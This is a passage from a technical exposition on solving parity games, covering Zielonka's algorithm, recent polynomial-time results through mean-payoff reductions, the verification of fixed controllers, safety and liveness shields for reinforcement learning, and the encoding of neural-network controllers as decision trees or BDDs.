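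For a game with 1,024 states, the two formulas give these upper bounds on the number of calls:

| Priorities | Zielonka's algorithm | Version with size limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 6.8 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10¹³ |

Games in verification often have three priorities, and for these the original algorithm has the better bound and the simpler code. In the experiments by Lehtinen and colleagues, it was faster than both quasipolynomial versions in most cases, but slower on the families of games that researchers had designed to make it take exponential time. Of the two quasipolynomial versions, the one with the better theoretical bound was slower in practice.

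### Symbolic steps and stored sets

For a symbolic program, we count predecessor computations and the number of sets in memory. An attractor takes at most *n* rounds of two symbolic steps, and each call computes at most two attractors, so Zielonka's algorithm needs at most 4*n* symbolic steps per call. If a loop replaces the second recursive call, the recursion is at most about *d* levels deep. Each level keeps a few sets, so memory use is proportional to the number of priorities.

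The version with size limits uses the same set operations. Every nested call lowers either *d* or ℓ, so the recursion is at most about *d* + 2 log₂ *n* levels deep. A symbolic program can therefore solve a parity game in quasipolynomially many steps while keeping few sets in memory.

Fixpoint evaluation has a sharper trade-off between steps and stored sets. Reusing intermediate results lowers the exponent of *n* in the number of steps from *c*, the number of priorities, to about *c*/2 + 1, but the program may then have to store about as many sets as it takes steps. Chatterjee and colleagues found an algorithm that takes the same number of steps but stores at most linearly many sets. They then reduced the exponent to *c*/3 + 1.

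All these bounds count each set as one unit, however large its diagram is, so even a small number of sets may not fit in memory.

### A polynomial-time claim that fails

The preprint *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, November 2025) presents an algorithm meant to solve parity games with *n* states and *m* moves in time proportional to *n*²(*n* + *m*), but a game with seven states shows that the algorithm is wrong. The game follows the preprint's convention that the lowest recurring priority decides the winner.

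| State | Priority | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| s (Even's) | 1 | t, u |
| t | 0 | y |
| u | 2 | s |
| y | 1 | y′ |
| y′ | 1 | y |
| z | 3 | z′ |
| z′ | 3 | z |

Odd wins from every state. If Even moves from s to t, the play then stays in y and y′, where only priority 1 recurs. If Even instead keeps returning to s through u, the lowest recurring priority is again 1. Odd also wins from z and z′, where only 3 recurs.

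The algorithm first looks for a region that Even wins, and takes t and u as candidates because their priorities are even. Next, it marks s as harmless despite its odd priority, because Even can force the play from s to t, which has a lower even priority. It then discards t because t leads to y, but it never rechecks the mark on s, which depended on t. The set {s, u} passes all further tests, and the algorithm declares Even the winner there.

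The error is in the proof that each region the algorithm finds is a dominion. Recomputing the marks after each removal would avoid this particular mistake, but the preprint contains no proof for that version.

### The results of October and November 2026

The progress that did hold up came from a larger class of games. In a mean-payoff game, every move has a numerical reward. The player Max wants a high long-run average reward, and Min wants a low one. In a stochastic game, the successor of some states is also random. The quasipolynomial methods for parity games had not carried over to either class.

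On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counts 372 open problems that they solve. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web page that sorts the results for theoretical computer scientists, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The running time for stochastic mean-payoff games with an input of *L* bits is 2 to a power of order (log *L*)².

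Soleymani and Farina (2026) gave another quasipolynomial algorithm in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. If future rewards count slightly less than present ones, the values of a game's states are the fixed point of a function that updates each state's value from the values of its successors. Applying this function repeatedly converges to the fixed point, but can be very slow. Soleymani and Farina instead enclose the fixed point in a cube and shrink every side by an eighth per round. Their algorithm needs no information about the game except the function's output at the points it evaluates.

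Neither result improved on the 2017 bound for parity games. The improvement came in late November, when Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, where the players take turns and see every move. That same month, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, still called the existence of such an algorithm a major open problem.

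Parity games contain no chance, so solving them requires only part of this result. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proves a theorem that covers that part. Let *N* be the number of states plus the number of moves plus 2, and let *k* be the number of random states. The algorithm computes the exact value of every state and an optimal positional strategy for each player. The number of arithmetic operations it uses is *N* raised to a power of order 2ᵏ. This number does not depend on the size of the rewards, and it is polynomial in *N* when *k* is fixed. The case *k* = 0 covers all mean-payoff games without chance. The theorem is weaker than the result Kalai reported for stochastic games in general, because the exponent grows with *k*.

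The algorithm for *k* = 0 first counts future rewards slightly less than present ones, using a discount factor so close to 1 that the strategies it finds are also optimal for the long-run average. It keeps one strategy per player and computes what each strategy guarantees against the best response. The true value of each state lies between the two guarantees. In each round, the algorithm changes some moves so that the largest gap between the guarantees shrinks by at least half. Lu and colleagues show that all possible gaps fall into polynomially many ranges, and that a gap can stay in one range for only polynomially many halvings. The gap therefore reaches zero after polynomially many rounds, even when the rewards are huge.

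The algorithm decides which moves to change by solving another fixed-point problem, using a construction from OpenAI's 24 November work on linear programming. Linear programming means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers already had a polynomial-time method for it, but the number of operations could grow with the number of digits in the input. In OpenAI's algorithm, the number of operations no longer depends on the number of digits.

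### From parity games to mean-payoff games

An older reduction connects the theorem to parity games, which Lu and colleagues do not discuss. Even becomes Max, Odd becomes Min, and every move out of a state with priority *p* gets the reward (−*n*)ᵖ, where *n* is the number of states. Rewards are thus positive for even priorities and negative for odd ones, and each priority outweighs all lower ones.

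Both kinds of game have optimal positional strategies, and when both players use them, the play ends in a cycle that visits at most *n* states. Suppose the highest priority on the cycle is an even number *p*. At least one move on the cycle earns *n*ᵖ. Each of the other moves, of which there are at most *n* − 1, costs at most *n*ᵖ⁻¹. The total is therefore at least

*n*ᵖ − (*n* − 1) · *n*ᵖ⁻¹ = *n*ᵖ⁻¹ > 0.

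If *p* is odd, the total is negative for the same reason. So player Even wins the parity game from exactly those states where the mean-payoff game has a positive value.

On the packing station, *n* is 6, so priorities 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of −6, 36 and −216. If Even always takes the slow lane, the worst cycle for Even goes from idle through a waiting order and the slow lane back to idle. This cycle earns 36 − 6 − 6 = 24 in three moves, an average of 8. If Even always takes the fast lane, Odd can keep jamming it, and the average is −6. A broken station earns −216 on every move. The value is 8 in the five working states and −216 in v4, which matches the winning regions.

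The largest reward has about *d* log₂ *n* binary digits, so the reduction takes polynomial time. Soleymani and Farina place it in a longer chain:

- Checking a formula of the modal mu-calculus reduces to solving a parity game.
- A parity game reduces to a mean-payoff game.
- A mean-payoff game reduces to a stochastic game with perfect information.

The theorem for *k* = 0 covers mean-payoff games, and the algorithm Kalai reported covers stochastic games. Through this chain of reductions, either result puts parity games, and therefore mu-calculus model checking, in polynomial time, which answers the question from 1991.

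The algorithm in this proof is too slow to use in practice, so Zielonka's algorithm remains the better choice for now. The fixed-point construction explores a tree with at least 2¹⁹ + 1 queries at every inner node, and the number of queries grows roughly as the 60th power of the number of states. With the constants in the proof, one round on a game with six states, such as the packing station, takes more than 10⁷⁴ queries. Later work may lower these numbers a great deal, since the constants were chosen to keep the proof short.

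Another result from autumn 2026 is closer to practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) studies strategy iteration, which improves a strategy step by step and is very fast on typical inputs. The paper proves that a variant takes polynomial time on average when the rewards are changed slightly at random. This does not transfer easily to parity games, because the reduction from parity games produces rewards from *n* up to *n*ᵈ, and a change that is small relative to the largest reward can still exceed the smaller ones and alter the winner.

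### Games described by circuits or decision diagrams

"Polynomial time" in these results means polynomial in the number of states. A verification tool usually starts with a short description of the game, such as a circuit or decision diagram over *m* bits, rather than a list of states. This description can represent a game with 2ᵐ states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can still take time exponential in *m*.

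Ninety bits can describe the joint state of thirty packing stations with six states each, but there are 6³⁰ joint states, or about 2 × 10²³. A program that took a billionth of a second on each would run for seven million years. Symbolic solvers can be much faster when the sets of states are regular, but no algorithm can be much faster on all such games.

The reason is that games given by circuits are EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly these exponential-time problems. At each step of such a machine, one of two players chooses how the computation continues. Even tries to make the machine accept and Odd tries to prevent it, so the computation is a game on the machine's configurations. A configuration fits in polynomially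 many bits, and a small circuit can check whether one configuration follows from another. Even only has to reach an accepting configuration, so two priorities are enough.

Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm can solve every circuit-described game in time polynomial in the size of the description. The 2026 algorithms do not move the problem to a lower complexity class. With *d* priorities, Zielonka's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power *md* time, which is already exponential in the size of the description as long as *d* is polynomial in that size. A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games only replaces *d* in that exponent with a constant.

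Checking a given controller needs less memory. Once the controller is fixed, only Odd makes choices, and Odd wins if some reachable cycle has an odd highest priority. A program can guess such a cycle one move at a time, storing only the current state, one state on the cycle to recognise when the cycle closes, and the highest priority so far. By Savitch's theorem, a program that cannot guess also needs only polynomial memory. If circuits describe both the controller and the environment, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME, and most researchers believe it is smaller. But the known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, so fixing the controller does not remove state-space explosion either.

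## Once the controller is fixed, is a two-player game still needed?

Checking whether a fixed controller meets an LTL specification does not require a two-player game, because only Odd still has choices. Gazda and Willemse (2013) call such a game solitaire in *Zielonka's Recursive Algorithm*. The check is then a search for a path that violates the specification, and Marzari and colleagues define the LTL check of a trained policy in the same way.

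Solving the two-player game is still useful for determining whether any controller could succeed and which actions a controller can take without giving up a win. Shields, which correct a learned controller while it runs, depend on knowing those actions.

### Searching for a bad cycle

Odd can win a one-player game if and only if Odd can reach a cycle whose highest priority is odd. Odd wins by going round such a cycle forever. Conversely, suppose the highest priority that occurs infinitely often on a path is an odd number *p*. From some point on, no higher priority occurs. Since there are finitely many states, some state of priority *p* occurs infinitely often after that point, and the path between two of its occurrences is a cycle with highest priority *p*.

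To find such a cycle, a program discards all states that it cannot reach from the initial state, and then does the following for each odd priority *p*:

1. Delete every state with a priority above *p*.
2. Split the remaining graph into strongly connected components.
3. Look for a component that contains a state of priority *p* and at least one move.

In such a component, a path leads from the state of priority *p* back to itself without meeting a higher priority. Splitting a graph into components takes time proportional to *n* + *m*, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of moves, so the whole check takes order *d*(*n* + *m*) time for *d* priorities. Gazda and Willemse mention a refinement that replaces *d* by log *d*, though most implementations use the simpler version. These times are for a graph with all its states listed. If circuits describe the system instead, the check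 is PSPACE-complete, as explained in the previous section.

For the packing station, the check gives different results for the two controllers.

| | Controller A (always fast lane) | Controller B (always slow lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from v0 | v0, v1, v2, v3 | v0, v1, v5 |
| Cycle with highest priority 1 | v1 → v2 → v3 → v1 | none |
| Cycle with highest priority 3 | none | none |
| Never broken | yes | yes |
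| Idle infinitely often | no | yes |

A fails because of the loop through v1, v2 and v3, in which it clears one jam after another and the station never becomes idle. B passes because, once we delete v0, which has priority 2, the only reachable move left is from v1 to v5, and it is not part of a cycle.

Many training methods produce controllers that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation. If the specification has to hold on every run, the program keeps every action with a positive probability in the graph and lets Odd choose among them, so a controller that forces a jammed lane once in a million times fails.

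### Zielonka's algorithm on one-player games

A general parity-game solver can also do this check, but Gazda and Willemse found that Zielonka's algorithm can take exponential time even when only one player has choices. Their example has 3*n* states, all belonging to Even.

| State | Priority | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₀ | 2 | *c*₀ |
| *c*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to 2*n* − 1 | *i* + 2 | *c*ᵢ₋₁ |
| *u*ⱼ, for *j* from 1 to *n* | 1 | *u*ⱼ and *c*₂ⱼ₋₁ |

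Even wins from every state by moving down the chain to *c*₀ and staying there. (Adding 1 to every priority and swapping the players turns this into a game where only Odd chooses, as in the check of a controller.)

The top state of the chain has the highest priority, which is odd. Odd cannot force the play there, so the algorithm removes only this state. That cuts *u*ₙ off from the chain and leaves it only a loop at priority 1. The next state down has an even priority, and no move leads to it any more. The algorithm removes it too and solves the rest, which is the same game for *n* − 1 plus the isolated *u*ₙ. It determines that Odd wins *u*ₙ, removes *u*ₙ, and makes a second call, which solves the game for *n* − 1 again. The work therefore doubles each time *n* grows by one. A game of 150 states takes at least 2⁵⁰ calls, more than a quadrillion.

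The shortcut in the symbolic version from the third section would skip the second call here, because Odd's attractor to *u*ₙ adds no states. But adding one state for each *j*, with priority 2*j* and a single move to *u*ⱼ, is enough to stop the shortcut from applying.

Gazda and Willemse point out that splitting the game into components only once, before solving it, doesn't help if extra moves from *c*₀ to all the *u*ⱼ make it a single component. Splitting the graph again at every recursive call works. Suppose that only player *q* has choices in a component.

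- If the highest priority favours *q*, then *q* can reach it from everywhere in the component. The attractor covers the whole component, and the first call receives no states.
- If the highest priority favours the opponent, the first call may find states where *q* wins. In that case *q* can reach them from everywhere in the component, and the second call receives no states.

Each component therefore leads to at most one nontrivial recursive call, on fewer states. Gazda and Willemse derive a running time of order *n*(*n* + *m*). With controller A, for example, the four reachable states form one component, whose highest priority is 2, at v0. Removing v0 leaves the loop of v1, v2 and v3, which Odd wins. Odd can reach this loop from v0, so Odd wins all four states.

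The direct search for cycles is still faster when we know that only one player has choices. But the modified algorithm can solve every parity game, and it still handles the easy ones in polynomial time. It can still take exponential time on two-player games. Gazda and Willemse give another family of these with 3*n* states that takes 2ⁿ calls even with repeated splitting.

### If jams are random

A fails because the environment may jam the fast lane every time. Suppose instead that each use of the fast lane jams with probability 0.3, independently of earlier uses. The probability of ten jams in a row is then about six in a million, and the probability of jamming forever is zero. An order encounters 0.43 jams on average. Every order leads back to the idle state with probability 1, so A also satisfies "idle infinitely often" with probability 1, whatever the pattern of arrivals. Researchers say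 that A wins almost surely but not surely.

Bertrand and colleagues count chance as half a player. If A is fixed, Odd controls arrivals and jams are random, the station is a 1½-player game, also known as a Markov decision process. If arrivals are random too, no player has any choices left. With probability 1, a run then enters a strongly connected component that it cannot leave and visits all the component's states infinitely often, so the check only needs the highest priority in each such component. For A, the component consists of v0, v1, v2 and v3, and its highest priority is 2, which is even, so A passes. The adversarial check also has to consider the smaller cycles inside the component, and one of them has an odd highest priority.

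The exact probability of a jam doesn't affect this result, as long as it is below 1. The two readings differ on liveness but agree on safety. A safety violation takes finitely many steps, so if each step has a positive probability, the violation does too. For a finite system, "never broken" therefore holds with probability 1 only if it holds on every run.

The right reading depends on what causes the jams. If they are independent, the adversarial check rejects A because of a run that has probability zero. But if an oversized parcel jams the lane on every attempt, A will retry it forever, and a calculation that assumes independence will miss the problem. The lane can also jam forever even if every attempt has some chance of success. For example, if wear raises the chance of a jam from 3/4 on the first attempt to 8/9, 15/16 and so on after each further jam, the lane jams forever with probability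 1/2. A finite model with fixed probabilities cannot represent this kind of drift.

A middle way is to write into the specification the assumption that if the controller uses the fast lane infinitely often, the lane delivers infinitely often. Under this assumption, A meets the specification. The assumption requires no probabilities, and engineers can examine it separately. But like the probabilistic result, this result sets no limit on how long an order may wait.

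### What only the two-player game can decide

Some specifications need two players even when the controller is fixed. An example is the branching-time property that the station can still become idle, whatever has happened so far. To test it, Odd picks a run to any reachable state, and Even then has to find a continuation from there to the idle state. Even chooses among the things that could happen, not among the controller's actions. A satisfies this property because the fast lane may deliver the next time.

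This game is easy to solve. Odd makes all the choices up to some point and Even makes all of them afterwards, so no strongly connected component contains choices by both players. Gazda and Willemse call such games nested solitaire, and repeated splitting solves them in polynomial time too. The priorities in this game also never rise along a play, and they prove that even the plain version of Zielonka's algorithm solves games with that property in time of order *d*(*n* + *m*). Other mu-calculus formulas can make the players' choices alternate forever, and checking them on a fixed system can be as hard as solving any parity game.

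The two-player game also shows whether retraining could help when a controller fails. Even wins from v0, so the fault lies in A, and a different controller can do better. On the station with the power cut, Odd wins from v0, so every controller fails and the designers would have to change the station, the specification or the assumptions about the environment. A win for Even is less conclusive, because Even sees the full state and a controller with poorer sensors may be unable to carry out Even's winning strategy.

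The winning regions show which actions keep a win possible. A controller action is fatal if it leads from Even's winning region into Odd's. On the packing station, the only fatal action is forcing the jammed lane, which moves from v3 to v4. Avoiding fatal actions is enough to meet a safety specification, because it can only fail after the play has left Even's winning region. It is not enough for a liveness specification, which can fail inside that region, as it does in A's endless loop.

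### Safety shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used the set of non-fatal actions to protect controllers during and after training. They derived their shield from a two-player safety game that combines an automaton for the safety specification with an abstraction of the environment. In each round the environment picks an observation and the controller picks an action. A program solves the game once, before training, and the shield then allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

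The shield can act before or after the controller. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished controller that was not designed to work with a shield. The controller can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

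One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. The controller opens and closes the inflow valve, and has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The game has 602 states, and its solution gives a shield that blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres in three seconds and fill the tank, which a check that looked only one step ahead would miss.

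Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then violate the specification with positive probability, whatever the controller does later. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the controller wins the game by definition, and the shield's guarantees no longer hold.

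The experiments cover five environments.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Simulated car | no crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Seaquest (Atari game) | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | not given |
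| Water tank | level limits and valve timing | under 1 s |

The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, the shielded controllers reached the best policy much sooner than the unshielded ones. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the training procedure can either punish the controller for the original action or credit that action with the replacement's reward. With the second option, the controller may keep choosing fatal actions that the shield has to correct. Neither option guarantees that the trained controller is safe by itself, so the shield must stay in place after training.

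Shields can also use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates probabilistic and worst-case shields on small grid environments. In the first environment, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, and the computation finds the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava. The experiments compare several thresholds for the shield. In the second, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes the worst about the adversary's moves, so the agent does not have to learn to escape by trial and error. In both cases, users can generate the model from the environment's code with a single call instead of writing it themselves.

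Marzari and colleagues note that most demonstrations of shielding with guarantees have been in small, discrete environments. On the packing station, a safety shield would also not change A's behavior, because it blocks only the move from v3 to v4, which A never makes.

### Strategy templates

A shield for liveness has to ensure progress without dictating every move. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a way to represent many winning strategies at once. Their strategy templates contain three types of rules about Even's moves:

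- Even must never take an *unsafe* move.
- Even may take a *co-live* move only finitely often.
- If the play visits the starting states of a *live group* of moves infinitely often, Even must take some move from the group infinitely often.

For the packing station, two rules are enough. Forcing the jammed lane, from v3 to v4, is unsafe, and the move from v1 to the slow lane, v5, is a live group by itself. B follows both rules, and so does a controller that takes the slow lane only on every hundredth visit to v1. A breaks the live-group rule. If a broken station could be repaired and the specification only required that it break finitely often, forcing the lane would be co-live instead of unsafe, so a controller could do it, but only finitely often.

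The algorithm that computes a template follows Zielonka's algorithm and has the same worst-case bound. Whenever it computes an attractor for Even, it also records live groups that lead towards the target. Every strategy that follows the resulting template wins.

The converse holds only for safety. In a safety game, a strategy wins exactly when it avoids the unsafe moves, which is why a safety shield can interfere so little. For liveness, Anand and colleagues give an example of a winning strategy that breaks the template, and the packing station has one too. A controller that tries the fast lane first and takes the slow lane only after a jam wins, because each order meets at most one jam. But if the fast lane never jams, this controller visits v1 infinitely often and never takes the slow lane, which breaks the template. A shield that enforced the template would sometimes push this controller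 into the slow lane unnecessarily.

Templates are useful because they are easy to combine. To handle a new requirement, a program can solve the game for it alone and add the resulting rules to the old ones. Two templates can conflict, for example if every move in a live group of one is co-live in the other. The program then adds the requirement that the play eventually avoid the affected states, and computes the templates again. This can miss solutions, but the tool PeSTel found the complete winning region in every test game. Anand and colleagues built these games from games of the annual synthesis competition and compared PeSTel with GenZiel, an extension of Zielonka's algorithm to several parity objectives.

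| Test | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | Games where PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 games with converted objectives, all given at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| Over 1,400 games with random objectives, all given at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| The same games, objectives added one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

PeSTel's averages are worse because of a few hard games in which Even wins nowhere. GenZiel detects this quickly, whereas PeSTel first has to process most of the objectives separately.

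Templates can also handle moves that stop working. In tests on more than 200 games, Anand and colleagues marked random moves as faulty and checked whether the remaining moves could still satisfy the template. Most games had no conflict even with 30% of the moves faulty, and the conflicts that did occur affected very few states.

### Enforcing liveness on a learned controller

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turned these templates into shields for learned controllers that choose actions at random. The shield changes the controller's probabilities at each step:

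1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
2. For a co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the controller has already taken it.
3. For an action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the controller last took an action from the group.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1, removes every action whose share is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again.

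The enforcement parameter γ controls how strongly the shield interferes, and an operator can change it while the system runs. The threshold θ turns a rising probability into a certainty. Suppose a controller for the packing station picks the fast lane with probability 0.99 and the slow lane with probability 0.01, and that γ and θ are both 0.1.

| Fast-lane choices since the last slow one | Probability of the slow lane |
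|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.505 |
| 40 | 0.802 |
| 89 | 1 |

The threshold at first removes the slow lane because its original share is too small. The slow lane's probability then rises until the fast lane's share falls to 0.1 and the shield removes the fast lane instead. The controller therefore takes the slow lane at least once in every 90 visits to v1, and the station becomes idle infinitely often on every run, even if the fast lane always jams.

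Without the shield, this controller would also take the slow lane infinitely often with probability 1, provided it always clears jams. Anand and colleagues observe more generally that, in a large class of systems, a controller that gives every action a positive probability already meets the liveness requirement with probability 1. But it may reach the goal extremely rarely. The shield makes it reach the goal more often, and a suitable template can extend the guarantee to every run.

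They also prove that small enough values of γ and θ keep the reward within any chosen distance of the original if the controller maximises its long-run average reward, the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, and Even wins everywhere in a strongly connected graph. However, the controller visits those states less often when γ and θ are small.

The main experiment used 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. On each, a robot had learned to collect as much reward as possible, and the shield had to make it keep returning to a separate goal region. Anand and colleagues counted visits and rewards over 100,000 steps. For comparison, they perturbed the controller's probabilities without a template, which made the robot wander until it reached the goal region by chance. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal region much more often, and the perturbed one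 never visited it often. Raising γ increased the visits but reduced the reward, more steeply when the goal region was far from the rewarding cells. The tools for the most similar shields were not accessible, so the experiment doesn't show how this method compares with them.

In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield could not correct this, since landing in the wrong place breaks no safety rule. The new shield abstracted the lander's continuous positions and speeds into a grid and enforced landing on the pad. Anand and colleagues published recordings of this test but no success rates.

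A liveness shield can also fail because its assumptions about the environment are wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a controller must reach its goals infinitely often if the environment meets certain assumptions. When the environment violates an assumption, the method repairs the specification and adapts the shield, weakening the goals only if they have become unachievable.

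The shields in *Follow the STARs* need the graph of possible moves but no probabilities. For a system with continuous states, this graph has to come from an abstraction. Safety requires the abstraction to include everything the real system might do, while liveness requires that the real system can actually make the moves that lead to the goal. Anand and colleagues leave to future work how to build abstractions that meet both requirements and still make it possible to measure how much a shield interferes.

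## How can a neural network be represented inside the game?

To check controllers A and B, we only had to delete the moves they never make. A trained network comes as a set of weights, not a list of moves. A program can use the weights to compute the action for one observation at a time, but a symbolic solver works on whole sets of states.

For each action *a*, the solver needs the set *C*ₐ of states in which the controller chooses *a*. Let Preₐ(*U*) be the states from which *a* can lead into *U*, and let Preₑ(*U*) be the states from which the environment can move into *U*. In the closed loop, the predecessors of *U* are

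Pre(*U*) = Preₑ(*U*) ∪ ⋃ₐ (*C*ₐ ∩ Preₐ(*U*)).

With this version of Pre, the rest of the solver can stay as it is. For controller A, the set for "fast lane" is {v1}, the set for "clear the jam" is {v3}, and the sets for the other two actions are empty. For a real network, finding these sets takes most of the effort.

### Querying the network in every state

If the model has finitely many states, a program can start at the initial state, query the network for its action, add the moves that action allows, and repeat this for every new state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the model this way from a trained controller, then checks the resulting model with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture, and the result holds for runs of any length.

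The program can also query the exact network that will be deployed, including its rounding. This matters because rounding weights to fewer bits can destroy properties that the original network had, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *BDD4BNN*.

This method requires one network query per reachable state. At 100,000 queries per second, a billion states take almost three hours, and the program has to list the states one by one, which decision diagrams are meant to avoid. The program can make fewer queries if the network observes only part of the state. For example, if a copy of the same network controls each of ten packing stations and observes only that station, two queries are enough, one for v1 and one for v3.

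Controllers that choose actions at random usually end in a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability. A check that covers every run keeps all these actions, as the previous section explained, so it ignores everything the controller has learned. A 2022 method always takes the most probable action instead. Its result is valid if the deployed controller does the same.

### Distilling the network into a decision tree

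A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, each on one variable, such as "is the parcel larger than 4?" *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network. Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier method for training trees directly did not scale even to cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

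*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes one round of VIPER as follows:

1. Run the latest tree in the environment and record the states it visits.
2. Label these states with the actions the network would take, and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data, giving each state *s* the weight *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*).
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

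After the last round, VIPER returns the best tree it has found. *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. On the packing station, the weight would be high when the lane is jammed, because forcing it ends all future deliveries, and much lower when an order is waiting. Step 1 runs the tree instead of the network so that the data includes states the tree reaches only through its own mistakes.

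Decision trees are easy to store in decision diagrams. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the state space, defined by an interval for each variable. If the bits of each variable are next to each other in the diagram's order, the diagram for a box over *n* variables of *b* bits has fewer than 2*bn* inner nodes. The diagram for the union of many boxes can be much larger, but the solver doesn't have to compute it. It can treat each leaf as a separate group of moves, like the groups in the split transition relations.

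A tree can still have too many leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of DAGGER, the imitation method it builds on, but still larger than they need to be for the same performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's trees can have too many nodes for a person to follow.

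A proof about the tree covers the network only if the two agree in every reachable state, and imitation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network always sends parcels of one rare size down the fast lane and all others down the slow lane. If that size never appears in the tree's training data, the tree may learn to use the slow lane for every parcel. The tree then passes the liveness check, while the network can retry the jammed fast lane forever. The safe choice is to deploy the tree instead of the network.

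### Compiling a binarised network into a decision diagram

In a binarised network, all weights and all signals between layers are +1 or −1, so the network is a Boolean function and a BDD can represent it exactly. Such networks are usually slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, but they can work as controllers. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022), Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained one for aircraft collision avoidance and checked its input-output behaviour with integer programming.

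A single neuron is easy to compile into a diagram. The neuron counts the inputs whose sign matches the corresponding weight, and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold *t*. If the diagram reads the inputs in order, it only has to track the count so far. Before it reads input *i*, the count has at most *i* possible values, so a neuron with 100 inputs needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 nodes. Many of these are unnecessary, because the result is settled once the count reaches *t* or can no longer reach it. Zhang and colleagues' construction uses *t*(*n* − *t* + 1) nodes for *n* inputs, which is at most 2,550 for *n* = 100.

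More precise weights make the diagram larger. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) bound its size at order *nW* for integer weights, where *W* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For real-valued weights, the bound is of order 2 to the power *n*/2. They also trained single neurons to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in images of 256 pixels. One decimal digit of precision in the weights gave 97.8% accuracy and two gave 98.6%. With five digits, compilation ran out of memory in all ten trials.

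A layer is much harder to represent than a single neuron, because a diagram that records the outputs of *m* neurons must track *m* counts. After *k* inputs, each count has up to *k* + 1 possible values, so the diagram can have up to (*k* + 1)ᵐ nodes at that depth, and at most 2ᵏ. After 50 inputs, the limit is 51 nodes for one neuron, 132,651 for three and 345 million for five.

The diagram for a complete network can be smaller, since many combinations of counts lead to the same action. Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) used this by learning the final diagram directly. Their program proposes a diagram, then uses a SAT solver (which searches for values that make a Boolean formula true) to look for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. If it finds one, it corrects the diagram and repeats. This can take as many rounds as the final diagram has nodes. Their networks had at most 64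 inputs and five hidden neurons.

BDD4BNN, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, instead compiles the network layer by layer. It returns one BDD per output class, representing the set of inputs for which the network picks that class. If the classes are actions, these are exactly the sets *C*ₐ. The experiments used networks that classify handwritten digits from images scaled down to various sizes. The table shows the results for all possible inputs, with an eight-hour time limit.

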